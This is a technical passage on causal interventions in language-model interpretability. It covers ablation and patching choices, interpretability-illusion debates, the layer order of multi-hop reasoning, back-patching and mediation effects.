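Pearl's theory represents a system as a structural causal model, which *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines as a tuple $M=\langle U,V,F,P(u)\rangle$. The variables in $U$ get their values from outside the system, with probabilities $P(u)$. Each variable in $V$ has its own deterministic function in $F$, which computes it from some of the other variables. The intervention $\operatorname{do}(Z=z')$ replaces the function for $Z$ with the constant $z'$ and leaves the other functions unchanged, so whatever depends on $Z$ responds to the new value.

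In a language model, the prompt $x$ comes from outside and the model computes the hidden states. If $F_k$ stands for everything that layer $k$ does, and $T$ is the last position, then

$$h_{k,t}=F_k(h_{k-1,1},\dots,h_{k-1,t}),\qquad p(x)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_{L,T})\big).$$

Setting the state at layer $\ell$ and position $s$ to a chosen vector $\tilde h$ gives a second run, marked here with primes:

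$$h'_{\ell,s}=\tilde h,\qquad h'_{k,t}=F_k(h'_{k-1,1},\dots,h'_{k-1,t})\quad\text{for } k>\ell.$$

All other states up to layer $\ell$ keep their ordinary values. The program recomputes every later layer and obtains a new output, $p(x\mid\operatorname{do}(h_{\ell,s}=\tilde h))$. The researcher then compares its top word with the original one. This comparison measures the total effect of the edit, including anything later layers do to compensate for it. To isolate one route, researchers also hold, or "clamp", other states at their ordinary values.

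Setting a value differs from observing it. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) illustrates this with a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees the sprinkler on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but someone who turns it on learns nothing about the weather by doing so. Observing corresponds to an ordinary conditional probability, $P(Y\mid Z=z)$, calculated from only the cases where $Z$ happened to equal $z$. Setting corresponds to $P(Y\mid\operatorname{do}(Z=z))$, where $Z$ no longer depends on its usual causes.

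The same difference appears in the earlier example, where another column always supplies Austin at three times the strength of Texas. In texts where the Texas coordinate is 2, the final scores are 2 for Texas and 6 for Austin, and the model gives Austin a probability of 98%. If a researcher takes a text where the coordinate is 1 and changes it to 2, the other column still supplies Austin at 3, so the scores are 2 and 3 and Austin's probability is only 73%.

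In most sciences, researchers can't calculate the second kind of probability so easily. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) points out that the distribution of the observed data does not determine the effect of an intervention, which also depends on the causal model. An epidemiologist has to run a trial or make assumptions about what causes what, and can never observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. An interpretability researcher has all the model's functions, can record every variable, and can run the same prompt twice with a single state changed, so no unmeasured cause can interfere. The meaning of the edit is still uncertain, because the researcher knows which 2,560 numbers changed but not whether they represented Texas.

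### What to put in place of the state

A do-intervention needs a replacement value, and researchers use many different ones. In the table, $h$ is the ordinary state at the site, and $\hat d_w$ is the unit-length direction for a word $w$.

| Edit | New state | What it leaves at the site | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Nothing | Does the answer depend on anything here? |
| Mean | $\mu$, the average of $h$ over reference texts | What the reference texts have in common | Does it depend on what sets this prompt apart from them? |
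| Noise | $h+\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$ | A blurred copy of everything | How much error in this state can the answer withstand? |
| Patch | $h(x')$, from a run on prompt $x'$ | What the two prompts share | Does it depend on what differs between them? |
| Remove one direction | $h-(h\cdot\hat d_w)\hat d_w$ | Everything perpendicular to $\hat d_w$ | Does it depend on the part along this word's direction? |
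| Push | $h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\hat d_w$ | Everything perpendicular to $\hat d_w$ | Can more of this word change the answer? |
| Swap | $h-(h\cdot\hat d_o)\hat d_o+s\,\lvert h\cdot\hat d_o\rvert\,\hat d_n$ | Everything outside the plane of the two directions | Does the answer follow when word $n$ replaces word $o$? |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) warns that researchers who remove something by setting it to zero have no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. Later layers developed during training alongside states that were almost never zero. Zeroing a hidden state also removes more than zeroing the output of one attention head. It removes everything the column has accumulated up to that layer, rather than a single addition to the residual stream.

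The mean is closer to what later layers normally receive. Substituting it deletes only information that varies across the reference texts, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. If these texts are all questions about state capitals, the mean retains the information that the answer should be a capital, but not which state the question is about. A badly chosen average can even preserve information about the prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate mean for each token position and notes that at the last position of the longest prompt, the mean is that prompt's own value. The paper also studies substituting the constant that raises the model's average error least.

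Researchers who use noise often add it to the prompt's embeddings instead of an intermediate state, and let the disturbance spread through the whole grid of hidden states. They can then copy clean states back one at a time to see which ones restore the answer.

Patching from a randomly chosen prompt is called resample ablation. McGrath and colleagues replaced states with those from 15 other prompts and found that the effect varied substantially from prompt to prompt, so researchers can learn little from a single patch of this kind. To answer a more specific question, researchers patch from a prompt that differs from the original in one word, such as Oakland instead of Dallas. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden can find components that distinguish the two, but will miss components that register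 only that the person is a political leader.

Removing a direction also changes the scores of related words. In the earlier example with "spider" at $(1,0)$ and "spiders" at $(0.8,-0.6)$, the state was $(3,1)$. Removing "spider" leaves $(0,1)$, and the score for "spiders" falls from 1.8 to $-0.6$. The edit sets the coordinate along the direction to zero, which may not be neutral here either. Researchers can set that coordinate to its mean instead.

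The swap formula in the table comes from Zahedi and colleagues, where $s$ is the strength of the new word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a different one. It puts the two word directions side by side in a matrix $V$ and finds the coefficients $c=V^\dagger h$ that best express the state in terms of them. Here $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, which allows for directions that overlap. The edit then exchanges the two coefficients, an operation written $\sigma$:

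$$h'=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big).$$

For example, suppose the two directions are perpendicular and a state has 3 units of Texas and 1 of California. The exchange gives 1 unit of Texas and 3 of California. The formula of Zahedi and colleagues removes Texas entirely and adds to the California already there, which gives 4 units of California at strength 1 and 7 at strength 2. Zahedi and colleagues also edit only one site, while Gurnee and colleagues usually apply the exchange at every token position and across a range of layers, so that later layers cannot restore the original word.

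### When the replacement decides the result

The value chosen to replace a hidden state can determine the conclusion. Suppose the hidden state is a single number $h$, and the later layers output "yes" if $h$ is above 1 and "no" otherwise. On one prompt $h$ is 4, so the answer is "yes". The average of $h$ over a set of reference prompts is 3.

Setting $h$ to zero changes the answer to "no". Setting it to its mean, 3, leaves the answer at "yes" because 3 is also above 1. Both results are correct, because the answer depends on $h$ being above 1 but not on how this prompt differs from an average one. A researcher who tried only the mean might conclude that $h$ plays no part in the decision, even though the later layers use nothing else.

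Other replacements also flip the answer in some cases but not others. Patching in a value of 0.5 from another prompt flips it, but patching in 2 doesn't. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 flips it in about 0.1% of runs, and noise with a standard deviation of 3 flips it in about 16%.

Replacing $h$ with its mean can be more disruptive than replacing it with zero. On a prompt where $h$ is 0.5, the model normally answers "no". Setting $h$ to zero doesn't change that answer, but setting it to the mean flips it. A claim that a decision depends on a step is therefore incomplete without the replacement value.

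*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes an attempt to cut a model down to the components that matter for one task. When the researchers replaced the other components' outputs with zeros instead of means, they had to keep more components to maintain performance. They argue that because every component writes to the same residual stream, zeroing an irrelevant one can disturb relevant ones in higher layers.

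Patching and removal can also give conflicting results. Suppose the answer is "yes" if the sum of two numbers is above 1. One prompt has 4 and 4, and another has 0 and 0. Copying either number from the first prompt into the second changes the second prompt's answer to "yes", which suggests that each number matters. But setting either number to zero in the first prompt leaves its answer at "yes", because the other number is enough. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves more generally that, without further assumptions, neither the effect of a patch nor the effect of removal sets a limit on the other. A patch's effect depends on the difference between two prompts, whereas the effect of removing a component depends on its value in the prompt under study.

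### Which direction to edit with

Pushes and swaps can use a word's direction from either the logit lens, $u_w$, or the Jacobian lens, $J_\ell^\top u_w$. Zahedi and colleagues compared the two on Gemma-3-4B-it.

Each prompt contained five worked examples followed by a new question, such as "Q: France" and then "A:", which the model completes with "Paris". The researchers tried to change the answer to "Tokyo" by either adding a vector towards "Tokyo", as long as the state itself, to the last token's state, or swapping France for Japan in the state at the token "France" and letting the model compute the capital. They edited one site at a time and tried every layer. They also tested products and their makers, antonyms, and English-to-French translation.

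Pushing along the logit-lens direction worked better than pushing along the Jacobian direction. On all four tasks, the logit-lens push made the chosen word the model's top prediction for at least 90% of items from layer 6, 7 or 8 onward. The Jacobian push reached that rate only from layers between 22 and 30, depending on the task (28 and 30 for the country and product tasks). At the layers where the logit-lens push worked best, it succeeded on every item, while the Jacobian push succeeded on at most 7%.

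The result was reversed for swaps on the two factual tasks. At strength 2, Jacobian swaps produced the new country's capital for 73% of pairs at layer 20, and the new product's maker for 45% at layer 21. Logit-lens swaps at the same layers succeeded on 2% and 16%, respectively.

Zahedi and colleagues attribute the difference to what happens to each vector afterwards. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a logit-lens direction added at the last token can reach the output almost unchanged. The Jacobian direction represents what later layers usually turn into the word, which makes it suitable for further computation at later tokens. The two directions are nearly unrelated in the middle of the model. Their average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) is 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. The size of the push may also contribute to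 the Jacobian direction's poor result, since derivatives describe small changes and this push was as large as the hidden state itself.

Random edits of the same size as the Jacobian swaps produced the target answer in at most 1% of cases, so disturbing the state is not enough. As a second control, copying the whole state from a prompt that named the new country or product succeeded in 99% and 95% of cases. This shows that the site carries the relevant information and gives an upper limit for a swap. On a separate set of 20 pairs per task, Jacobian swaps achieved 79% and 62% of the copy's success rate at the same layer. The swaps are much smaller edits than the copy, moving the state by only 1% to 5% of its length. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, so the swap probably did not break the computation.

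The whole-state control matters even more for antonyms and translations, where swaps with either direction succeeded in at most 7% of cases but copying the state worked in 80% to 88%. The swaps failed because the Jacobian lens represents these words poorly, but without the control, the failures could have been mistaken for evidence that the model doesn't use the word at that site. At layer 4, the lens ranks these words only around 200th at their own tokens, and words with more dictionary senses tend to rank lower. The researchers attribute this to the lens's averaging over contexts.

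An edit also has to come at an early enough layer to change the answer. In one prompt, replacing the hidden state at "Russia" with one from a prompt about Japan changed the answer to "Tokyo" at layers up to 21, but from layer 22 the model still answered "Moscow". By then, the information needed for the answer had already moved to later token positions.

The swaps fit Barez and colleagues' general statement that the logit lens has little use for interventions, but the pushes do not, because the logit lens did better there. A test on other models supports using the Jacobian direction to change what later tokens use. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) connects language models to an image encoder and adds the "cat" direction at the tokens of a picture of a dog. In GLM, a large model, adding the Jacobian direction at a fifth of the state's length put "cat" ahead of "dog" in 22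 to 24 of 24 cases. The unembedding direction and a random direction did so in at most one. But the Jacobian direction changed at most one of 12 cases in three smaller Qwen3 models, although they also answered the original questions correctly. An edit that works in one model may therefore fail in another, and size need not be the cause, because the models also differed in family and training.

### States the model never meets

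One objection to all these experiments is that an edited state may be unlike any state the model produces on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose the natural states for some concept fill a disc of radius $r$, and two of them lie at $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$ from the centre. A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the disc, about $1.41r$ from the centre, even though each coordinate is normal on its own. The paper extends the proof to nearly every other shape.

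Grant and colleagues also examined three common methods in real models, and all three produced states that departed measurably from the natural distribution. Some departures are harmless. If the next computation multiplies the state by a matrix $W$, then adding a vector $v$ with $Wv=0$ has no effect, because $W(h+v)=Wh$. They call other departures pernicious. An edit may activate neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs. If those neurons happen to favour the answer the researcher expects, the experiment succeeds through a mechanism the model never normally uses.

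An unusual mechanism is acceptable for controlling the model's behaviour, but not for explaining how it reached "Austin". A partial remedy is to use replacement values that occur naturally, such as a whole state copied from another prompt. The copied state may still not fit the states around it, for example when the lower layers represent Dallas and the copied state comes from Oakland. Random edits of equal size provide another check. In the experiment on Gemma, they hardly ever gave the right new capital, so an unusual state alone doesn't explain the successful swaps.

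### Dormant pathways

Edits to part of a state face a more specific objection from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They consider patches along a single direction. If $v$ has length one, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the states on two prompts, patching from A into B gives

$$h_B'=h_B+\big(v\cdot h_A-v\cdot h_B\big)\,v.$$

Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x,0,x)$, and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The output therefore equals $x$, which comes from the third number. The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so they call it disconnected. The second number could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant.

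The direction $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ combines the disconnected and dormant directions. Patching along $v$ from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden numbers from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. The patch produces the output for an input of 5 without changing the third hidden number, which normally carries the input to the output. The disconnected direction supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the dormant direction makes that difference affect the output.

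They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In their test sentences, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names. This method trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answer. Patching along the trained direction inside layer 8's feed-forward block reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. After they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching all the block's internal units slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. If the block normally carried the information, copying everything in it should have had at least some of the intended effect.

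A direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. Changing the state along this direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. The reduction was still 127.5% without the part of the direction that Makelov and colleagues treated as disconnected, and copying the whole state gave 123.6%. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem because everything earlier layers have added to a column passes through it. In a feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small, by contrast, at least three quarters of the internal dimensions have no effect on what the block adds to the stream.

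Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They first apply the test to the toy network's third number, which everyone agrees carries the input. Its direction, $(0,0,1)$, also has a disconnected part, because raising the third number by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output the same. Without that part, a patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would also reject the correct explanation.

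Wu and colleagues also question the results from GPT-2. The patch in the feed-forward block changed the model's final choice in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything, so they see no success that needs another explanation. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained this way may only return the answer from the other prompt and would probably not work for other facts.

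Makelov and colleagues anticipated part of this. They acknowledge that the roles in the toy network depend on the choice of coordinates, and that another choice would make the suspicious direction look like the genuine one. They defend their measure by noting that several components often contribute to one answer, so three shifts of this size together would change it. The reply shows that removing the disconnected part is an unreliable test on its own. But it doesn't explain why patching one direction in the feed-forward block moved the model towards the wrong name when patching the entire block did not. Comparing a partial edit with a copy of the whole state or component remains a useful check, and the factual swaps on Gemma pass it.

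### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful edits worked through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created cases where this is known, by adding hidden pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways had no effect on any of the test prompts but could become active after an edit. The researchers repeated the edit with the pathways switched off to tell whether its success had depended on them. The tasks were choosing between "he" and "she" and between singular and plural verbs.

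The distance between an edited state and its nearest natural neighbours was a poor warning sign. On the pronoun task, edits that succeeded through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural states than edits that succeeded through the ordinary mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the decision through a hidden shortcut, while the ordinary mechanism often needs a larger one. Researchers therefore can't dismiss the objection just because an edited state looks normal.

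Their alternative repeats the edited run but keeps each neuron in the later layers within the range it shows in ordinary runs that give the same answer. If the new answer loses most of its lead, it depended on abnormal activity. In the original models, without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits failed this test. The test caught 80% to 94% of the planted cases where neurons left their usual range, but at most 2.6% of those where every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. The low failure rate is therefore reassuring only about abnormal activity in individual neurons.

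Trained directions deserve the most suspicion. When the hidden pathways were present during training, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes on the pronoun task used the kinds that push neurons outside their range. Without planted pathways, about 30% of successes on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B still depended on abnormal activity when the researchers barred the search from the most obvious directions. Word directions from a lens don't come from a search for edits that give a particular answer, which leaves less room for such shortcuts, but Liu and Chen did not test them.

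## The order in which steps appear across layers

Applying a lens at every layer of a column gives a sequence of words from bottom to top. If "Texas" comes first in the Dallas question and "Austin" a few layers later, the model may have worked out the state and then used it to find the capital. This interpretation is correct only if the model computed the two results in the order they became readable and computed Austin from Texas.

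### Reading order and computing order

A result may become readable some layers after the model computes it. If a result A forms at layer $c_A$ and a lens first shows it at layer $r_A$, the delay is $\delta_A=r_A-c_A$. For two results A and B,

$$c_B-c_A=(r_B-r_A)-(\delta_B-\delta_A).$$

A result can appear at a late layer because the model computed it late or because the lens could not translate it into a word any earlier. For example, if "Texas" appears four layers before "Austin", but "Austin" takes four layers longer to become readable after the model forms it, then the model formed both at the same layer.

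The delays can be longer than the gaps that researchers want to interpret. In Gemma-3-4B-it, Zahedi and colleagues applied two lenses at the token for a US city. The city's state was among the Jacobian lens's top five words from a median of layer 7, but among the logit lens's top five only from layer 22. Both lenses read the same hidden states, so the 15-layer difference comes from the lenses. A delay can also be negative, as when the tuned lens shows an answer before the model has computed it.

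Even if Texas appears in a lower layer than Austin, the model may not have computed Austin from Texas. It might look up both directly from Dallas, with the lookup of Austin finishing later. If the model does compute Austin from Texas within a single column, the architecture requires Texas to form in a lower layer than Austin. But Texas may form in another column, so the order of readings in one column cannot rule out a chain.

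### A chain of arithmetic steps

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the order of readings agrees with a separate causal test. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly continued with 49. A person would compute 21, then 42, then 49. The researchers tracked how the Jacobian lens ranked these numbers at the last token across layers, again numbered from 0 to 100 by depth.

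All three numbers were absent in roughly the first third of the model. They then rose in the ranking together and separated only at around layer 71, where 21 reached the top. The number 42 reached the top about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Because the numbers rose together, a criterion that counted each as present well before it reached the top might place all three at about the same depth. At that stage, the state may represent little more than that the answer is a number of roughly this size.

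The paper's appendix tests these depths with an intervention that doesn't use the lens. Let $\mu_\ell(v)$ be the average hidden state at layer $\ell$ over many prompts in which the first sum equals $v$. To replace 21 with $v$, the researchers add the difference between two such averages:

$$h'_\ell=h_\ell+\mu_\ell(v)-\mu_\ell(21).$$

If the model then uses the new value, its answer should become $2v+7$, which is 67 for $v=30$. The researchers edited one layer at a time and compared the logit of the implied answer with the logit of 49. They then repeated the test for 42 and 49.

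Replacing 21 changed the answer at around layer 71, but not at lower or higher layers. Replacing 42 changed it at around layer 79, and replacing 49 only in the last few layers. These are the depths at which each number reached the top of the lens's ranking, so the delays seem to be small for this prompt. If the average for 30 had also contained 60 or 67, adding the difference at higher layers should have changed the answer too. Presumably it did not because the model had already used the first sum in the multiplication.

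The three numbers appeared in the same order in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the researchers also swapped word directions. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 much more likely, which is $63\times2+7$. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 much more likely, which is $63+7$. The same number led to different answers depending on which intermediate it replaced, so the later layers were calculating with it and not just passing it on to the output. These swaps are more direct evidence of a sequence of computations than the order in which the numbers appeared.

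However, readings can be in the right order and still omit steps, as they did here. The lens showed 21 only as a finished result, and swapping 4 or 17 for other numbers had almost no effect on the answer. The researchers conclude that the first addition happens in the part of the state that the lens cannot express in words. For the multiplication, the lens showed "doubled" and never a separate 2. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is $21\times3+7$.

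### States, countries and capitals

The order is less consistent for factual questions. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma for the capital of the state containing a US city in 46 questions, and for the capital of the country containing a city elsewhere in 51. It answered 25 of the first set and 30 of the second correctly. In most of its errors, it gave the intermediate step, the state or country, instead of the capital, such as Florida for Tampa or Switzerland for Zurich. For the correct answers, they recorded when each word entered a lens's top five at the last token.

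For US cities, the Jacobian lens showed the state before the capital in 92% of cases. The median layer was 23 for the state and 27 for the capital, out of 34 layers. The logit lens gave the same order but showed the state only from layer 25. As a control, the researchers looked for the state from a different question. It was in the top five for at most 16% of items at any layer, so the lenses were not listing states simply because the question mentions one.

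For world cities, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of cases. This pattern could come from a memorised link between city and capital, or from a two-step computation in which the country forms at the city's token and reaches the last token late or not at all. Swapping the country at the city's token nearly always produced the new country's capital, which favours the second explanation because a memorised link alone would not explain it. The order at the last token is therefore weak evidence against a chain. It is not strong evidence for one either, because swapping the state there rarely produced the new state's capital, even for US cities.

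### Moving a late state to an earlier layer

The order of steps can also help explain why a model may know both facts that a question requires and still fail to combine them. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, proposed that the model sometimes retrieves the first fact at too late a layer to look up the second.

Researchers built 82,020 questions from the database Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Answering this takes two lookups, called hops. The first finds the unstated intermediate, John Lennon, and the second finds the answer, Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, the researchers removed questions that a model could answer with a part missing, for example if it gave Yoko Ono for "The spouse of Imagine is". They tested six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters and used Patchscopes to have each model generate text describing its own hidden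 states.

In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the intermediate first appeared at layer 7.7 on average, at the token "Imagine" or its equivalent in other questions. The answer first appeared at layer 16.9 on average, at the last token. Biran and colleagues concluded that the model resolves the first hop in its lower layers and the second hop only afterwards. In four of the six models, the intermediate appeared later on average for questions the model got wrong than for those it got right.

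This order comes from comparing two different token positions. At the last token alone, the answer appeared at a lower layer on average than the intermediate in three of the six models on correctly answered questions. In LLaMA 2 13B, the averages were layer 16.9 for the answer and 18.2 for the intermediate. The two averages do not cover the same questions, because each includes only cases where Patchscopes found the word, but they fit the view that the intermediate often reaches the last token after the model has used it elsewhere.

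To test whether the second hop comes too late, Biran and colleagues invented back-patching. They record the hidden state at position $t$ and layer $n$, run the same prompt again, and insert that state at the same position in a lower layer $m$:

$$h'_{m,t}=h_{n,t},\qquad m<n.$$

In a model with 32 layers, a state moved from layer 20 back to layer 5 passes through layers 6 to 20 a second time. If the second fact is stored only in the lower layers, this second pass gives the model another chance to retrieve it.

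The researchers applied back-patching to questions that a model got wrong even though it answered each hop correctly on its own. Depending on the model and the token, back-patching produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of these questions. But the researchers counted a question as a success if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs. Some successes may therefore be due to chance, and the percentages are not the success rate of any particular edit. Back-patching also preserved 100% of the originally correct answers, but this is less impressive because only one pair had to preserve each answer.

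The location of the successful layer pairs is better evidence. At the last token, back-patching worked best when it moved the state from an upper layer to a low one, as we would expect if the model had run out of layers. Biran and colleagues do not consider back-patching a practical way to improve answers, because nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

### Answers that appear before their intermediates

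Later work questioned whether models resolve hops in order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied two-, three- and four-hop questions in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. They used only questions where the model correctly answered both the whole question and each hop on its own. They used Patchscopes to compare the layer where the first intermediate answer appeared at the subject token, such as "Imagine", with the layer where the final answer appeared at the last token.

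In Llama 3 8B, among questions where both words were readable, the answer appeared at an earlier layer than the first intermediate in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions. On average, two-hop questions still followed the expected order, with the intermediate at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1. The average order was reversed for four-hop questions, with the answer at layer 4.2 and the intermediate at layer 5.6.

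It would be surprising if a 32-layer model had worked out a four-hop answer by layer 4. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Patchscopes output from low layers is noisy and may name a common country or city by chance. Recording the earliest layer at which a word appears amplifies this noise, because one chance match is enough to set the result. When they discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the questions, the reversal almost vanished, with the intermediate at layer 5.9 and the answer at layer 5.8. In GPT-J-6B, the average order for four-hop questions was not reversed even without filtering, with the intermediate at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5.

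Their explanation is that a model follows several routes at once. If $\pi$ stands for a route from the question $x$ to the answer, then

$$P(\text{answer}\mid x)=\sum_\pi P(\pi\mid x)\,P(\text{answer}\mid \pi,x).$$

A model can reach an answer by working through each intermediate step in turn, or by recalling a likely answer directly from the wording of the question. Direct recall could produce an early guess that later layers confirm or replace. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reviews research with a similar idea, that lower layers favour statistically likely words and higher layers refine them using the context.

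To test whether the early answers affect the final one, Liu and colleagues ran each question a second time with noise added to the subject's embedding. They copied single states from this noisy run into the ordinary run and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J-6B, replacing low-layer states had a larger effect at the last few tokens than at the subject. In Llama 3 8B, the effect was much smaller at the last tokens than at the subject. The early answers are therefore least important in the model where the reversal is clearest, and many of them may have little effect on its decision.

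If a model has several routes to an answer, back-patching may work for another reason. Liu and colleagues suggest that moving an upper-layer state down strengthens the direct recall of the answer. This could help even if the intermediate did not arrive too late, so the success of back-patching does not show which explanation is right.

### Whether longer chains use more layers

If a model carries out steps one after another, problems with more steps should involve higher layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this pattern without relying on a readout of the intermediates. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the computation in later layers at later tokens. With $e_\ell$ as the size of the effect of skipping layer $\ell$, they defined a depth score:

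$$d=\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}.$$

The score rises when higher layers matter more. It did not increase with the number of hops in factual questions or the difficulty of math problems, in samples of 20 examples per level.

Csordás and colleagues also replaced the hidden state of one token at one layer with an average state, to find the last layer at which the model still needs that token. In an arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the model, including those needed only for the later steps. They conclude that the model does not build later steps on earlier ones, and that its upper half mainly refines the probabilities for the next word. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for step-by-step reasoning,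 also underuse their depth.

This does not seem to be a fixed limit of transformers. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, they did use more layers for later steps. Fine-tuning a Llama model on such problems mostly did not have this effect.

The results for Llama conflict with the arithmetic chain in Claude Opus 4.5, which runs through the top 30% of the layers. However, the two results come from different measurements as well as different models. The depth score counts effects on later tokens, so it could miss the chain in Opus, which appears at the last token and produces the next word. The replacement test could also miss such a chain. If attention copies all the numbers into the last column by the middle of the model, the numbers' own columns all stop affecting the answer at the same depth, even if the last column then computes the steps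 in sequence.

The researchers also found that skipping a layer in the upper half of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on the work of later layers, even when they included the current token. This result is harder to reconcile with a hidden chain, so Llama may lack a late chain of the kind found in Opus, at least on school-level mathematics problems like the ten they tested.

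## What it means for a decision to need a step

An intermediate step can appear at the right layer, before the answer it should lead to, and the model may still give the same answer without it. Most tests of whether the answer depends on the step use the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 account of causation, in which an event E depends on an event C if E would happen with C and would not happen without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that interpretability research mostly takes this account for granted.

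In the Dallas question, the decision needs the step "Texas" if removing that step would stop the model from answering "Austin". The value that replaces "Texas" should not favour any other state. If a researcher substitutes "California", the answer may change because "California" was added, even if the model could have answered "Austin" without "Texas".

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let $Z$ be the state that holds the step, with the ordinary value $z$ and the replacement $z'$. Let $M$ stand for the other states between $Z$ and the output, with values $m$ in the ordinary run and $m'$ in the edited run. $Y(x)$ measures the output on prompt $x$, for example as the logit for Austin. Following McGrath and colleagues, the total, direct and indirect effects of the edit are

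$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{TE}&=Y(x\mid \operatorname{do}(Z=z'))-Y(x),\\
\mathrm{DE}&=Y(x\mid \operatorname{do}(Z=z',\,M=m))-Y(x),\\
\mathrm{IE}&=Y(x\mid \operatorname{do}(Z=z,\,M=m'))-Y(x).
\end{aligned}$$

The total effect of a step is the change in the decision when we edit the step and let everything after it respond. The direct effect is the change when we edit the step but hold the other states at their ordinary values. The indirect effect is the change when we leave the step unedited and give the other states the values they would have had after the edit.

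In a toy model with $m=2z$ and output $y=z+m$, changing $z$ from 1 to 0 lowers the output from 3 to 0, a total effect of $-3$. The direct effect, from changing $z$ while holding $m$ at 2, is $-1$. The indirect effect, from changing $m$ to 0 while holding $z$ at 1, is $-2$. These two effects add up to the total, but that isn't true of every model. If the output is $z\times m$ instead, it falls from 2 to 0 when either number becomes 0, so all three effects are $-2$.

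In a transformer, only states in the last column can directly affect the answer, because information from other columns has to pass through attention to reach it. McGrath and colleagues show that applying the logit lens to a block's output gives approximately its direct effect, provided the divisor in the final normalisation stays fixed. A step like Texas may influence "Austin" almost entirely indirectly, since later layers still have to look up the capital.

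An internal state of a model mediates an effect if the effect passes through it. To test whether the representation of Texas mediates the effect of the city on the answer, a researcher can change Dallas to Oakland in the prompt while holding that representation fixed. If the model still answers "Austin", the city affects the answer through the representation. If it answers "Sacramento", the city affects the answer by another route.

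Testing each link of a chain separately doesn't show that the end of the chain depends on the start. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller expects such cases to be common in neural networks, except where all the information has to pass through one bottleneck, such as the entire residual stream.

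Tests that measure effects only on the final answer can also miss earlier steps. In Pythia 70M, a small open model, researchers had found a component that promotes the next number in a list, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring effects on that component's activity instead, and found a chain leading up to it: detectors for single numbers in layer 0, for sequences of numbers in layer 1, and for increasing sequences in layer 2.

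### One run and the average over many

Each of these effects is specific to one prompt and one replacement value, but researchers usually report an average or a flip rate over many prompts. An average can hide dependence. If removing a step lowers the right answer's logit by 2 on half the prompts and raises it by 2 on the other half, the average effect is zero, even though removing the step changes the logit on every prompt.

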